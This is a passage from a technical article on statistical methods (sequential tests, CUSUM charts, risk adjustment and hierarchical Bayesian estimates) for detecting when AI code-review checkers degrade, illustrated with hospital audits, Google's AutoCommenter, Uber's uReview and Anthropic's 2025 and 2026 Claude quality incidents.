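| 60 | 13 or more | 7 or fewer |
| 80 | 16 or more | 10 or fewer |

The average number of verdicts the test needs is the average final total divided by the average change per verdict. A degraded checker's total rises on average by 0.25 × 0.916 − 0.75 × 0.182 = 0.092 per verdict. Its test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so the average final total is about 0.9 × 2.944 = 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.092 gives about 29 verdicts. A healthy checker's total falls on average by 0.072 per verdict, which gives about 37 verdicts.

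A test with a fixed sample size needs about 65 verdicts for the same error rates. At 20 verdicts a week, that takes more than three weeks, while the SPRT takes an average of a week and a half for a degraded checker and just under two weeks for a healthy one. No other sequential test with error rates as low needs fewer verdicts on average (Lauritzen, 2004, *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*). A single SPRT run can still take more than 65 verdicts, so a team with a deadline needs a rule for undecided cases.

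As with the weekly cut-off, many flags are false when most checkers are healthy. If one of the twelve checkers is degraded and the team tests each of them once, only about 63% of the test's flags are correct. Lowering α to 0.5% would raise that share to about 95% and the upper limit to 5.25. The test would then need about 52 verdicts on average to decide on a degraded checker. The wait may be worthwhile before a decision as final as retirement.

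### Choosing the two rates

The SPRT only tests which of two rates fits the data better, so the choice of rates matters as much as the choice of error probabilities. The lower rate should be the baseline, and the higher should be the smallest rate that would justify action. That threshold depends on how much harm false reports do and can't be determined from the data. With enough data, a test will detect a change too small to be worth a repair, which is a reason Heinrichs gives for setting such a tolerance.

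The test needs more verdicts when the two rates are close together. Testing 10% against 15%, with the same 5% error rates, would take about 217 verdicts on average if the true rate were 15%, which is eleven weeks of data for one checker.

If the true rate lies between the two candidates, the running total drifts slowly, and at 16.6% it has no tendency to move in either direction. The following figures use Wald's approximation, which ignores overshoot.

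| True rejection rate | Chance of declaring the checker degraded | Average number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 37 |
| 15% | 35% | 52 |
| 16.6% | 50% | 52 |
| 20% | 78% | 44 |
| 25% | 95% | 29 |

The test takes longest and is least reliable when a checker's true rate lies between the two chosen rates. That is tolerable if the rates are well chosen, because the team could reasonably keep or repair such a checker. If the team would definitely want to repair a checker at 15%, an alternative rate of 25% is too high.

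The test ends early when the true rate lies beyond both candidates, but the result can be misleading. Poloniecki and colleagues tested a death rate of 15% against 20% on the transplant data, and the test accepted 20% at operation 56. With their error limits, it would take about 210 operations on average if the true rate were 20%. It stopped early because the death rate in the first years was much higher than either candidate, with 14 of the first 42 patients dying within 30 days. Of the two candidates, 20% was the right choice, but it was well below the death rate in those years.

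### Allowing for difficult cases

Surgeons who take on sicker patients lose more of them, so a fair test has to use risk adjustment, which compares each surgeon's results with what those patients' conditions would predict. Risk adjustment can also reveal a problem that comparison with a single benchmark would miss. Poloniecki and colleagues had data on risk factors, such as the patient's and donor's ages, for the last 132 transplants in the series. The death rate for these transplants was 18%, only slightly above the 15% benchmark but about twice the 9% that the risk factors predicted.

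Cases differ in difficulty for a component, just as patients differ in risk. Suppose people reject 5% of a healthy checker's findings on small code changes and 20% on large ones. If two thirds of the verdicts concern small changes, the overall rejection rate is 10%. If the team then starts a major rewrite and two thirds of the verdicts concern large changes, the rate rises to 15% even though the checker hasn't changed. The ordinary SPRT would then falsely signal degradation about 35% of the time.

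The remedy is to give each verdict a score that reflects the difficulty of its case. In odds, a healthy rate of 10% is 1 to 9 and a degraded rate of 25% is 1 to 3, so degradation multiplies the odds of a rejection by three. If it does so for every kind of case, then a case with a healthy rejection rate of p has these scores:

- for a rejection, ln(3/(1 + 2p))
- for an acceptance, −ln(1 + 2p)

At p = 0.10, these are the familiar +0.916 and −0.182.

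| Kind of change | Healthy rate | Degraded rate | Score for a rejection | Score for an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 13.6% | +1.003 | −0.095 |
| Large | 20% | 42.9% | +0.762 | −0.336 |

Even a healthy checker is often wrong on a large change, so a rejection there counts for less and an acceptance counts for more. The limits stay at ±2.944. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) brought this kind of adjustment to the cumulative sum chart, a relative of the SPRT.

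In hospitals, the adjusted test gives results close to those of slower official reviews. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied it to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, using a doubling of the odds of death as the threshold. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals. The study treated the state's classification as correct, but that classification was also a statistical judgement, so an extra alert was not necessarily false.

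Adjustment works only for differences that somebody has recorded. The Shipman Inquiry commissioned a trial of similar monitoring on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. The researchers adjusted for age and allowed for unmeasured differences between doctors' patients. Twelve doctors triggered an alarm, including Shipman. Many patients of the other eleven had died in care homes, which probably explained those doctors' high death rates. Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such a method is a screening tool and that an alarm should start a cautious investigation.

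A team that monitors checkers can prepare for this by recording the size of the change, the programming language and the age of the code with each verdict. When an alarm comes, it's worth looking at the kind of cases the checker has been receiving before looking at its prompt. But the team shouldn't adjust for anything the checker produces, such as a confidence score. If a fault made the checker report doubtful findings with low confidence, adjusting for confidence would make the extra rejections look expected.

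### From a single decision to continuous monitoring

The SPRT suits one-time decisions, such as whether a newly repaired checker is good enough to keep. It assumes that the true rate stays the same throughout, and it stops once it reaches a decision. In the transplant series, only 1 of 23 patients died in 1998, but the test had accepted the higher death rate years earlier. Poloniecki and colleagues note that the test has no provision for reversing such a decision.

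Letting the total run on also delays the detection of later faults, and the delay grows the longer the checker has worked well. Suppose a checker is healthy for ten weeks and then degrades. After 200 verdicts in those ten weeks, its total has fallen to about −14.5. It must then climb 17.4 to reach the upper limit, which takes 189 verdicts on average, or more than nine weeks.

The credit is evidence about the wrong period. Verdicts from before a change carry no information about what happened after it, so a monitor should count only those since the change. The date is unknown, but we can try every possible one. If Sₙ is the running total after n verdicts, the evidence for a change just after verdict k is Sₙ − Sₖ. The strongest case for any change is therefore the current total minus its lowest value so far:

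Cₙ = Sₙ − min(S₀, S₁, ..., Sₙ).

There is no need to keep the history. If zₙ is the score of the latest verdict, the same quantity is

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ).

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up the same scores as the SPRT but never falls below zero. It is equivalent to a chain of SPRTs with the lower limit at zero, in which every "healthy" result immediately starts a new test. Bourazas notes that it is optimal, in certain respects, for detecting a shift of a given size.

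Dividing both scores by 0.182 makes the arithmetic easier, because an acceptance is then worth −1 and a rejection almost exactly +5. The SPRT's upper limit of 2.944 becomes about 16, and the example below signals at 17.

| Verdict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (A) or rejected (R) | A | A | R | A | A | A | A | A | A | R | R | A | R | A | R |
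| Running total | −1 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 18 |

Five acceptances cancel the single rejection at verdict 3. Four rejections in the last six verdicts then raise the CUSUM to 18, which triggers a signal. The running total reaches only 15 because the earlier verdicts had left it at −3. The CUSUM was last at zero after verdict 9, which suggests that the change began around verdict 10. An engineer can use that date to look for a cause, such as a new prompt or model version.

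Each restart begins a new test that can raise a false alarm by chance, so the CUSUM will eventually raise one on any healthy checker. A team therefore has to choose the limit by average run length instead of error probability. A limit of 17 is too low for continuous use because it gives a healthy checker a false alarm every 19 weeks on average. The next table compares higher limits with the weekly charts of the previous section. I have assumed a CUSUM that starts at zero, 20 verdicts a week, and a check after every verdict.

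| Rule | Average run length, healthy | Average run length, degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chart, 6 rejections | 89 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 25 | 92 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| Weekly chart, 7 rejections | 419 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Weekly chart, 7 rejections, plus the two-of-three rule | 185 weeks | 2.9 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 33 | 414 weeks | 2.9 weeks |

With a limit of 33, the CUSUM gives false alarms about as rarely as the three-sigma chart and detects a degraded checker almost two weeks sooner. In that time, the degraded checker would have shown developers more than 50 extra false reports. The two-of-three rule is as fast as the CUSUM but gives more than twice as many false alarms. The CUSUM is faster than the chart partly because it doesn't have to wait for the end of the week, so a team that looks only on Fridays would lose some of this advantage.

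The CUSUM also detects changes it wasn't designed for. If a fault pushes the rejection rate to 60%, the CUSUM signals after about 13 verdicts, within the first week. At 15%, the average score is slightly negative, so the CUSUM drifts back towards zero and takes about 21 weeks to signal. The three-sigma chart would take 46 weeks. A team that wants to catch a rise to 15% sooner can run a second CUSUM with scores for 10% against 15%, but it will have more false alarms.

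British hospitals use these methods routinely. PICANET, the audit of children's intensive care, uses a risk-adjusted SPRT that Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed during the Shipman Inquiry. Each unit follows its own results, but a central team also monitors them, using explicit thresholds for further scrutiny. Spiegelhalter argues against letting the units decide when scrutiny is needed, because they have shown "considerable self-deception about emerging problems". The author of a checker is in a similar position, so someone else should also receive its alarms.

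Changing the limit cannot make up for a lack of verdicts. With a limit of 33, the CUSUM needs about 59 verdicts on average to detect a rise from 10% to 25%. Collecting them takes three weeks in the running example, but would take about 20 weeks for a checker that gets three verdicts a week.

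## Google's AutoCommenter: estimating many error rates from few ratings

The maintainers of a component that gets three verdicts a week can't wait 20 weeks for a decision, so they need evidence from outside its own record, and the natural source is the other components. Google had this problem in an extreme form with AutoCommenter, a language model that points out breaches of good coding practice in C++, Java, Python and Go. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues, 2024) describes its release in 2022 and 2023. Every comment links to the page for the guideline that the code breaks, and the system eventually cited 330 different pages. Each page is effectively a separate component, because the model can apply one guideline well and another badly.

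About 3,000 volunteers began using AutoCommenter in July 2022. They could rate a comment thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and reviewers could also click "Please fix". The team tracked the useful ratio, which is the share of positive responses among comments that got any response. It equals one minus the rejection rate. Within days, volunteers filed many complaints about a single page on Python imports. The guideline had changed in early 2022, but the model had learned from older review comments. Retraining it would have been slow and expensive, so the team wrote a filter to suppress the outdated comments.

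That fault was easy to find because many people ran into it at once. Other faults were harder to see, and after several months the useful ratio had levelled off at about 54%, below the 80% the team wanted before a wider release. In April 2023, 15 developers from partner teams judged about 370 comments that already had feedback, without seeing what the original developers had clicked. They found 60% of the comments useful, while the original developers had found 54% useful.

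The raters' notes explained many of the rejections. Some guideline pages covered several topics, so readers couldn't tell which advice applied. Comments about a missing full stop were correct but not worth returning to the editor to fix. The model had also learned a C++ guideline recommending one function over another, and it applied this even where the code needed the other function.

The team identified 17 pages whose comments developers couldn't act on. Suppressing those comments raised the useful ratio from 54% to 66% as measured by developers' feedback, and from 60% to 74% as measured by raters' labels. The team then suppressed comments from five similar pages that the raters hadn't seen and rewrote the summaries for the most frequently cited pages. With these changes, the system reached the 80% target. About half of Google's developers got AutoCommenter in July 2023, and the rest got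 it in October.

### Measuring a gain on the ratings that chose the pages

The gains of 12 and 14 points are probably too high, because the team calculated them on the same ratings it had used to choose the 17 pages. A page can look bad just because a few poor comments happened to land in the sample. Removing such a page improves the score on that sample but doesn't improve future comments.

Suppose comments from each of 100 guideline pages are useful 60% of the time, and each page gets three ratings. By chance, about six pages will get three bad ratings and another 29 will get two. If the team suppresses the 17 worst-rated pages, the useful ratio among the remaining ratings rises from 60% to 68%, but new comments from the remaining pages will still be useful only 60% of the time.

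Google's ratings were about this sparse. The 85 most cited pages produce 90% of AutoCommenter's comments. If the rated comments were distributed the same way, those 85 pages had about four ratings each, and the other 245 had 37 in total.

Some of Google's gain was surely real. The team had the raters' reasons as well as their scores, and a page that covers several topics will confuse readers whichever comments are sampled. Developers and raters judged the same comments, so having two sets of labels helps less than it seems to. If a page's few sampled comments happened to be poor, the page would look bad to both groups.

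One remedy is to choose which pages to suppress using half of the ratings and measure the gain on the other half, but that would leave about two ratings for each of the 85 busiest pages. Measuring the gain on verdicts that arrive after the pages are suppressed is more practical. The later 80% is better evidence in this respect, though it also reflects the rewritten summaries and the five extra pages.

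The same care applies when verdicts feed directly into a component, as they do with Bugbot's learned rules. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues study medical algorithms that are retrained as new patients arrive. They keep the data for retraining separate from the data for monitoring, because their statistical guarantees fail if past outcomes influence the predictions being monitored.

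### Letting components share evidence

A tutorial for Stan, a language for Bayesian modelling, describes three ways to estimate many rates from yes/no data. Estimating each rate separately produces extreme estimates for components with few verdicts, while pooling all the verdicts into one rate hides the differences a team is looking for. A hierarchical model falls between these two. It assumes that the components' rates differ but come from a shared distribution, so each component's verdicts also help estimate the other components' rates.

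Let θ be a component's true rejection rate. A convenient choice for the shared distribution is the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

If people reject x of the component's n outputs, the probability of that result is proportional to θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

θᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹.

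This is another beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. It is the posterior, meaning the distribution of plausible rates after the verdicts. Its average is

(a + x)/(a + b + n).

The shared distribution, or prior, therefore counts as a + b extra verdicts, of which a are rejections. Beta(2, 8) adds ten verdicts with two rejections, which would suit a system that already meets Google's target of 80% useful. Now take two guideline pages, one with 2 rejections in 3 verdicts and the other with 20 in 30. Both have a raw rejection rate of 67%, but the estimates are very different:

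- for 2 in 3, (2 + 2)/(10 + 3) = 31%
- for 20 in 30, (2 + 20)/(10 + 30) = 55%

Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. The first page's own record supplies 3 of the 13 verdicts in its estimate, or 23%, while the second page's supplies 75%. In the example with 100 identical pages, a good hierarchical model would estimate little variation beyond chance and put every page near 40% rejection. It would then correctly predict almost no gain from suppressing the worst 17.

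The calculation extends to verdicts with more than two grades. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gets equally simple formulas for these by using the Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the beta distribution. A team could use them to count "wrong" separately from "correct but trivial", which would have been informative for the comments about missing full stops.

### Where the shared distribution comes from

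The model estimates a and b from how much the components differ. If all components had the same rate p, their rejection counts would vary only by chance, with the binomial variance np(1 − p). Real differences between components increase the variance to

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1)].

The larger a + b is, the more alike the components are. Suppose that in one week the twelve checkers of the running example collect 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 rejections in 20 verdicts each. If every checker had the average rate of 11.25%, chance alone would give these counts a variance of 2.00. Their actual variance is 2.57, which implies that a is about 7.4 and b about 58. The prior therefore has the weight of about 65 verdicts, more than a checker collects in three weeks. As a result, the estimated rates range only from 8.6% to 15.6%, although the raw rates range from 0% to 30%.

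With twelve components, this shortcut is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the last checker had 5 rejections instead of 6, a + b would jump from 65 to about 970. With 4 rejections, the counts would vary less than expected by chance, and the formula would show no differences between checkers. Ten weeks of history would give a steadier estimate than one week.

A fully Bayesian analysis treats a and b as unknown too and averages over their plausible values. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows why this matters, using estimates of how much the software around a model affects its benchmark scores. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, the variance due to that software had a posterior median of 0.19 but a mean of 0.27, because much larger values were also plausible, which a single best estimate missed.

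In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI evaluations, including ones with fewer than 20 data points per group. Their software draws thousands of plausible values for every parameter in four independent runs, then checks that the runs agree. They recommend priors that rule out absurd values without determining the result. Before using a prior, they simulate data from it to check whether it implies anything unreasonable.

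### When a bad component is rare

If the checker with 6 rejections really has degraded to a rate of 25%, the estimate of 15.6% is much too low, because eleven mostly healthy checkers have pulled it towards their average. Shrinkage reduces the typical estimation error across all components, but increases it for the unusual component that a monitor is meant to find.

For example, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, publishes death rates for heart attack patients at each hospital. Its model gives hospitals with little data estimates close to the national average. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, analysed 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals, half of which had 79 patients or fewer. No small hospital had enough patients to show that its own estimate was wrong, but together the small hospitals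 clearly had higher death rates than the model estimated.

George and colleagues corrected this by shrinking each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals that treat a similar number of patients. In the simplest version of their model, the odds of death fall by about 22% for each tenfold increase in patient volume. They fitted the models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months. The versions that included volume predicted the new deaths better.

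A team can run the same check on its components. Suppose an agent has 40 rarely used rules, and the model estimates that people will reject about 20% of their findings. The team should then see about 24 rejections in the next 120 verdicts on those rules. If it sees 42, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though each rule has only three new verdicts. The model should then give rare rules their own average. A good rare rule will start with a worse estimate and need some verdicts of its own to overcome it.

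Grouping doesn't help when a bad component has nothing in common with other bad ones. The problem is then the shape of the shared distribution. If it has a single peak around 11%, a rate of 25% is treated as an extreme case of ordinary variation, even though a broken checker is in a different state from the others. George and colleagues mention distributions that allow more extreme values and models that sort hospitals into clusters.

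In the simplest cluster model for the running example, a checker is either healthy, with a 10% rejection rate, or degraded, with a 25% rejection rate, and the prior chance that it has degraded is 1 in 12. Six rejections in 20 verdicts are 19 times as likely from a degraded checker as from a healthy one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 11 by 19 gives odds of 19 to 11, or a 63% chance that the checker has degraded.

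| Verdicts on the suspect checker | Estimate with a single hump | Estimate with two states | Chance it has degraded, two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rejections in 20 | 15.6% | 19.5% | 63% |
| 12 rejections in 40 | 18.4% | 24.6% | 97% |

The two-state model reaches the right answer much faster here because it starts with the right two rates. If degraded checkers had a rate of 15%, the single hump would describe them better. A team that isn't sure can combine the two models by putting most of the probability on an ordinary hump and the rest on a wide distribution of higher rates.

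### Many small groups at Uber

Uber has to estimate error rates for many small groups of comments from its review agent, uReview. The agent gives every comment a confidence score and drops those below a threshold. Choudhary and colleagues explain that Uber sets a separate threshold for each assistant, programming language and category of comment, using developer feedback and evaluations. The system can also suppress whole categories. Comments about readability, minor logging changes and style did poorly, while those about bugs and missing error handling did well. In 2025, developers who rated comments found 75% of them useful.

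Dividing the feedback by assistant, codebase and category leaves few verdicts in each group. About 2,500 of uReview's comments now get feedback each week. With three assistants, Uber's six codebases and, say, ten categories, there would be 180 groups, which would average about 14 verdicts a week. Many would get far fewer, because some categories rarely arise in some languages. Choudhary and colleagues don't say how many ratings a category needs before the system suppresses it, so it isn't clear how well Uber protects good categories from being suppressed after a chance run of bad ratings.

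A hierarchical model can handle such groups by splitting the rate into parts. It works with the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which can take any value, so that adding parts together never produces an impossible rate:

log-odds of rejection = overall level + assistant + language + category + remainder.

Each kind of part has its own shared distribution. If languages hardly differ, the model estimates a narrow spread for the language effects and shrinks them strongly, but it shrinks the category effects only a little if categories differ a lot. The remainder allows a particular combination, such as security comments on Go code, to differ from the estimate based on its parts alone. A new combination with no verdicts still gets a sensible starting estimate from its assistant, language and category.

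The levels also keep groups with more data from dominating the overall estimate. Luettgau and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, of which it answered 47% correctly, and 6,768 reasoning questions, of which it answered 84% correctly. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two scores. Likewise, an agent-wide rejection rate mainly reflects the components that comment most.

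Developers' later behaviour is a second source of evidence, and it covers far more comments. uReview reviews the final code five more times and counts a comment as addressed if it never reappears. Bond and Ketkar put the share of comments addressed at about 67% in 2026, and at almost three quarters for serious problems. At Google, Vijayvergiya and colleagues estimated that developers resolved about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments, although only about 10% of its code-review comments received explicit feedback.

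A team could use these rates as the starting estimate for each group and then correct it with verdicts. Bond and Ketkar also classify developers' written replies as positive or negative, which yields more verdicts without asking anyone to click a button. They expect human feedback to become scarcer as agents write and review more of the code, which would make borrowing evidence between groups more important.

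### Turning an estimate into a decision

The posterior gives the probability that a rate exceeds a limit, and a team can weigh that probability against the costs of being wrong. Let P be the probability that a component's rejection rate is above 25%. Keeping the component costs B if it is bad, so the expected cost is P × B. Suppressing it costs G if it is good, so the expected cost is (1 − P) × G. Suppression is the cheaper choice when

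P > G/(G + B).

With the Beta(2, 8) prior, a guideline page with no verdicts has a 30% chance of being above the limit. The chance is 65% for a page with 2 rejections in 3 verdicts, and more than 99.9% for a page with 20 in 30. If losing a good page is as bad as keeping a bad one, the threshold is 50% and the team should suppress both pages that have verdicts. If losing a good page is four times as bad, the threshold is 80% and the team should suppress only the page with 30 verdicts.

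A sharp limit has an awkward consequence, though. It treats a rate of 24.9% as harmless and a rate of 25.1% as just as bad as 60%. Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about safety thresholds for AI models, where a single score just above or below the line says little. It is often more realistic to attach a value to each report. If a correct report is worth v and a false one costs c, an average report is worth (1 − θ)v − θc. The component is worth keeping if its expected rejection rate is below

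v/(v + c).

Only the posterior average of θ matters in this version, because the value is linear in θ. If a false report does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the break-even rate is 25%. Both pages have averages above that, at 31% and 55%, but four more acceptances would lower the first page's average to 23.5% and reverse the decision.

That possibility makes it worth asking for more verdicts before suppressing the first page. For comparing models, *Don't Pass@k* recommends collecting results until the range of plausible values is narrow enough. A team deciding about one component can stop sooner, once a few more verdicts are unlikely to change its decision. The second page already has enough verdicts to meet that condition.

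The choice of prior matters much more for the first page than for the second.

| Prior | What it assumes | Estimate after 2 rejections in 3 | Estimate after 20 rejections in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 8) | Average of 20%, components vary widely | 31% | 55% |
| Beta(20, 80) | Average of 20%, components are alike | 21% | 31% |
| Beta(4.6, 5.4) | Average of 46%, as for AutoCommenter before the suppression | 51% | 62% |
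| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate is equally likely | 60% | 66% |

With a break-even rate of 25%, all four priors lead to suppressing the second page. For the first page, the second prior leads to the opposite decision from the other three. A team can try several plausible priors, act if they all lead to the same decision, and otherwise collect more verdicts.

When a team checks the results often, the posterior probabilities stay accurate only if the shared prior is right. In that case, 80% of the components with an 80% posterior probability of being bad are bad, no matter how often the team checks. A sequential test requires no assumption about how many components are bad, but its false-alarm rate depends on the chosen healthy rate.

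Evidence from AI evaluations favours hierarchical models when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, though, because a model can make them stable by pulling them all hard towards the average. The paper also notes that hierarchical models remain rare in AI evaluation.

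*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a non-Bayesian framework for small samples, although one of the intervals it recommends is Bayesian. It argues that the choice between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods matters less than the common failure to report any uncertainty.

### Allowing rates to change

Like the SPRT, the model so far assumes a constant rate, so old verdicts count as much as new ones. Suppose a checker gets 2 rejections a week for ten weeks, then degrades and gets 5 a week for the next four. Its overall rate is 40 rejections in 280 verdicts, or 14.3%, which still looks fairly healthy.

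A simple fix is to give old verdicts less weight. If the team multiplies the previous totals of rejections and verdicts by 0.8 each week before adding the new ones, the same checker's rate reaches 19.3% after the four bad weeks. Discounting makes the estimate noisier because it never uses more than the equivalent of 100 full-weight verdicts. For a checker that stays healthy, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, a third of the error in a single week's rate. With a smaller multiplier, the estimate would follow changes faster but be noisier.

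A random-walk model does this more formally. It lets each checker's log-odds move by a small random amount every week and estimates the typical step size from all the checkers together. If rates have been steady across the agent, it treats one bad week mostly as noise. It handles slow drift well but spreads a sudden break over several weeks, so a team that suspects a break on a particular date should model it directly.

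A Bayesian model can also estimate whether and when a break happened. Feng and colleagues compared one with a version of the CUSUM that allows for an uncertain baseline. With well-chosen priors, the two raised alarms at similar times. The CUSUM ran in seconds, but the Bayesian method took hours, with its software repeating the entire calculation after every new patient. Feng and colleagues also found no ready-made software for long-term monitoring, and they wanted clearer advice on choosing priors before recommending the Bayesian method for practical use.

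The software has improved since 2022. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is now a free Python package, though it is designed to analyse logs from completed evaluations. Computing time is also less of a problem for code-review checkers than it was in that comparison. With a fixed beta prior, each verdict only adds one to a count, and a team could refit a larger hierarchical model overnight once a week. The team could use the CUSUM to raise alarms after every verdict and the hierarchical estimates to decide how to respond.

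## Claude's 2025 quality drop: detecting change after an update

A component can get worse overnight without being edited, because something it depends on has changed. Users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, saw its quality drop this way in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the drop to three faults in the systems that run the model.

The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or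 obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround had hidden this last bug since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The share of messages that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

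Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the routing fault on September 4, thirty days after the fault appeared. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped isolate the bugs.

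Anthropic's own checks missed the problem, although it ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group of users first. The evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations. It also decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build better tools for investigating feedback.

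### A second episode in 2026

Similar complaints followed in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less thinking before each answer |
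| Old reasoning deleted once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to 20 | Worse code |

The causes had little in common with those of 2025. The lower reasoning effort was a deliberate trade-off to cut long waits, and internal tests had already shown slightly weaker results. But as in 2025, detection was hard because each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

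Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction to keep answers short. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The deletion bug was hard to reproduce because two unrelated changes interfered, and one of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

Users had meanwhile gathered their own evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes Laurenzo, a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD, who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to LeadDev. Tool calls within a session depend on each other, so the number of sessions is a better measure of the amount of evidence.

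### How a small fault disappears in an overall rate

Suppose that a routing fault like the one in 2025 hits the code-review agent of the running example, and that people reject 50% of the affected findings instead of 10%. If it affects 0.8% of findings, the agent's overall rejection rate becomes

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 50% = 10.3%.

The next table compares two ways of finding the fault, both with 5% error rates and a sample size fixed in advance. The first tests the overall rate, using the 240 verdicts a week that the twelve checkers together collect. The second tests only verdicts from the faulty route, 13 of which are enough to tell 50% from 10%.

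| Share of findings affected | Overall rejection rate | Verdicts needed, overall rate | Time, overall rate | Time, faulty route alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.3% | about 96,000 | nearly 8 years | 7 weeks |
| 16% | 16.4% | about 300 | 9 days | 2 to 3 days |

A fault that affects a share s of the verdicts raises the overall rate in proportion to s, so the number of verdicts needed to detect the rise grows roughly as 1/s². If the team splits the verdicts by route, the other routes no longer dilute the rise. The team then only has to wait for enough verdicts from the faulty route, which takes time proportional to 1/s.

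Seven weeks is still longer than the 24 days the real fault stayed near 0.8%, so a team with this few verdicts would probably have missed it until the share rose. Misrouted users also tended to stay misrouted, so if the 13 verdicts came from two or three people, they would be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

A team can split its verdicts only by what it has recorded, and Anthropic's customers couldn't see which server had handled a request. They could have recorded the model version, the cloud provider, the prompt version and the kind of task. For the 2026 deletion bug, the useful split would have separated sessions that had been idle for an hour from the rest, but few people would have thought of that in advance. Every extra split adds a chance of a false alarm, so the team needs a correction like the false discovery rate procedure described for control charts.

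Splitting results by task can be informative even in a small test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Claude by hand on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but tasks that required output in JSON, a structured data format, often changed. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its answers in extra metadata. After such a change, the program that posts a checker's findings could fail to read them, even if the findings were as good as before.

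In the same test, a database function passed every check one day and failed one the next, even though the model was the same. The paper suggests a silent change to the infrastructure as the cause. One failure is weak evidence of that, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Unannounced changes seem to be common, though. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each request asked for one token (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. The researchers compared each day's probabilities with the previous day's and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

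A probe like this can give a team a date to investigate, but it can't show whether the findings got worse. Drift can also come from outside the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the retrieval system, the tools and the way users give feedback as other sources. A team should therefore log the date of every change it makes or learns about, so it can compare those dates with the timing of any rise in rejections.

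### What to do with the old verdicts

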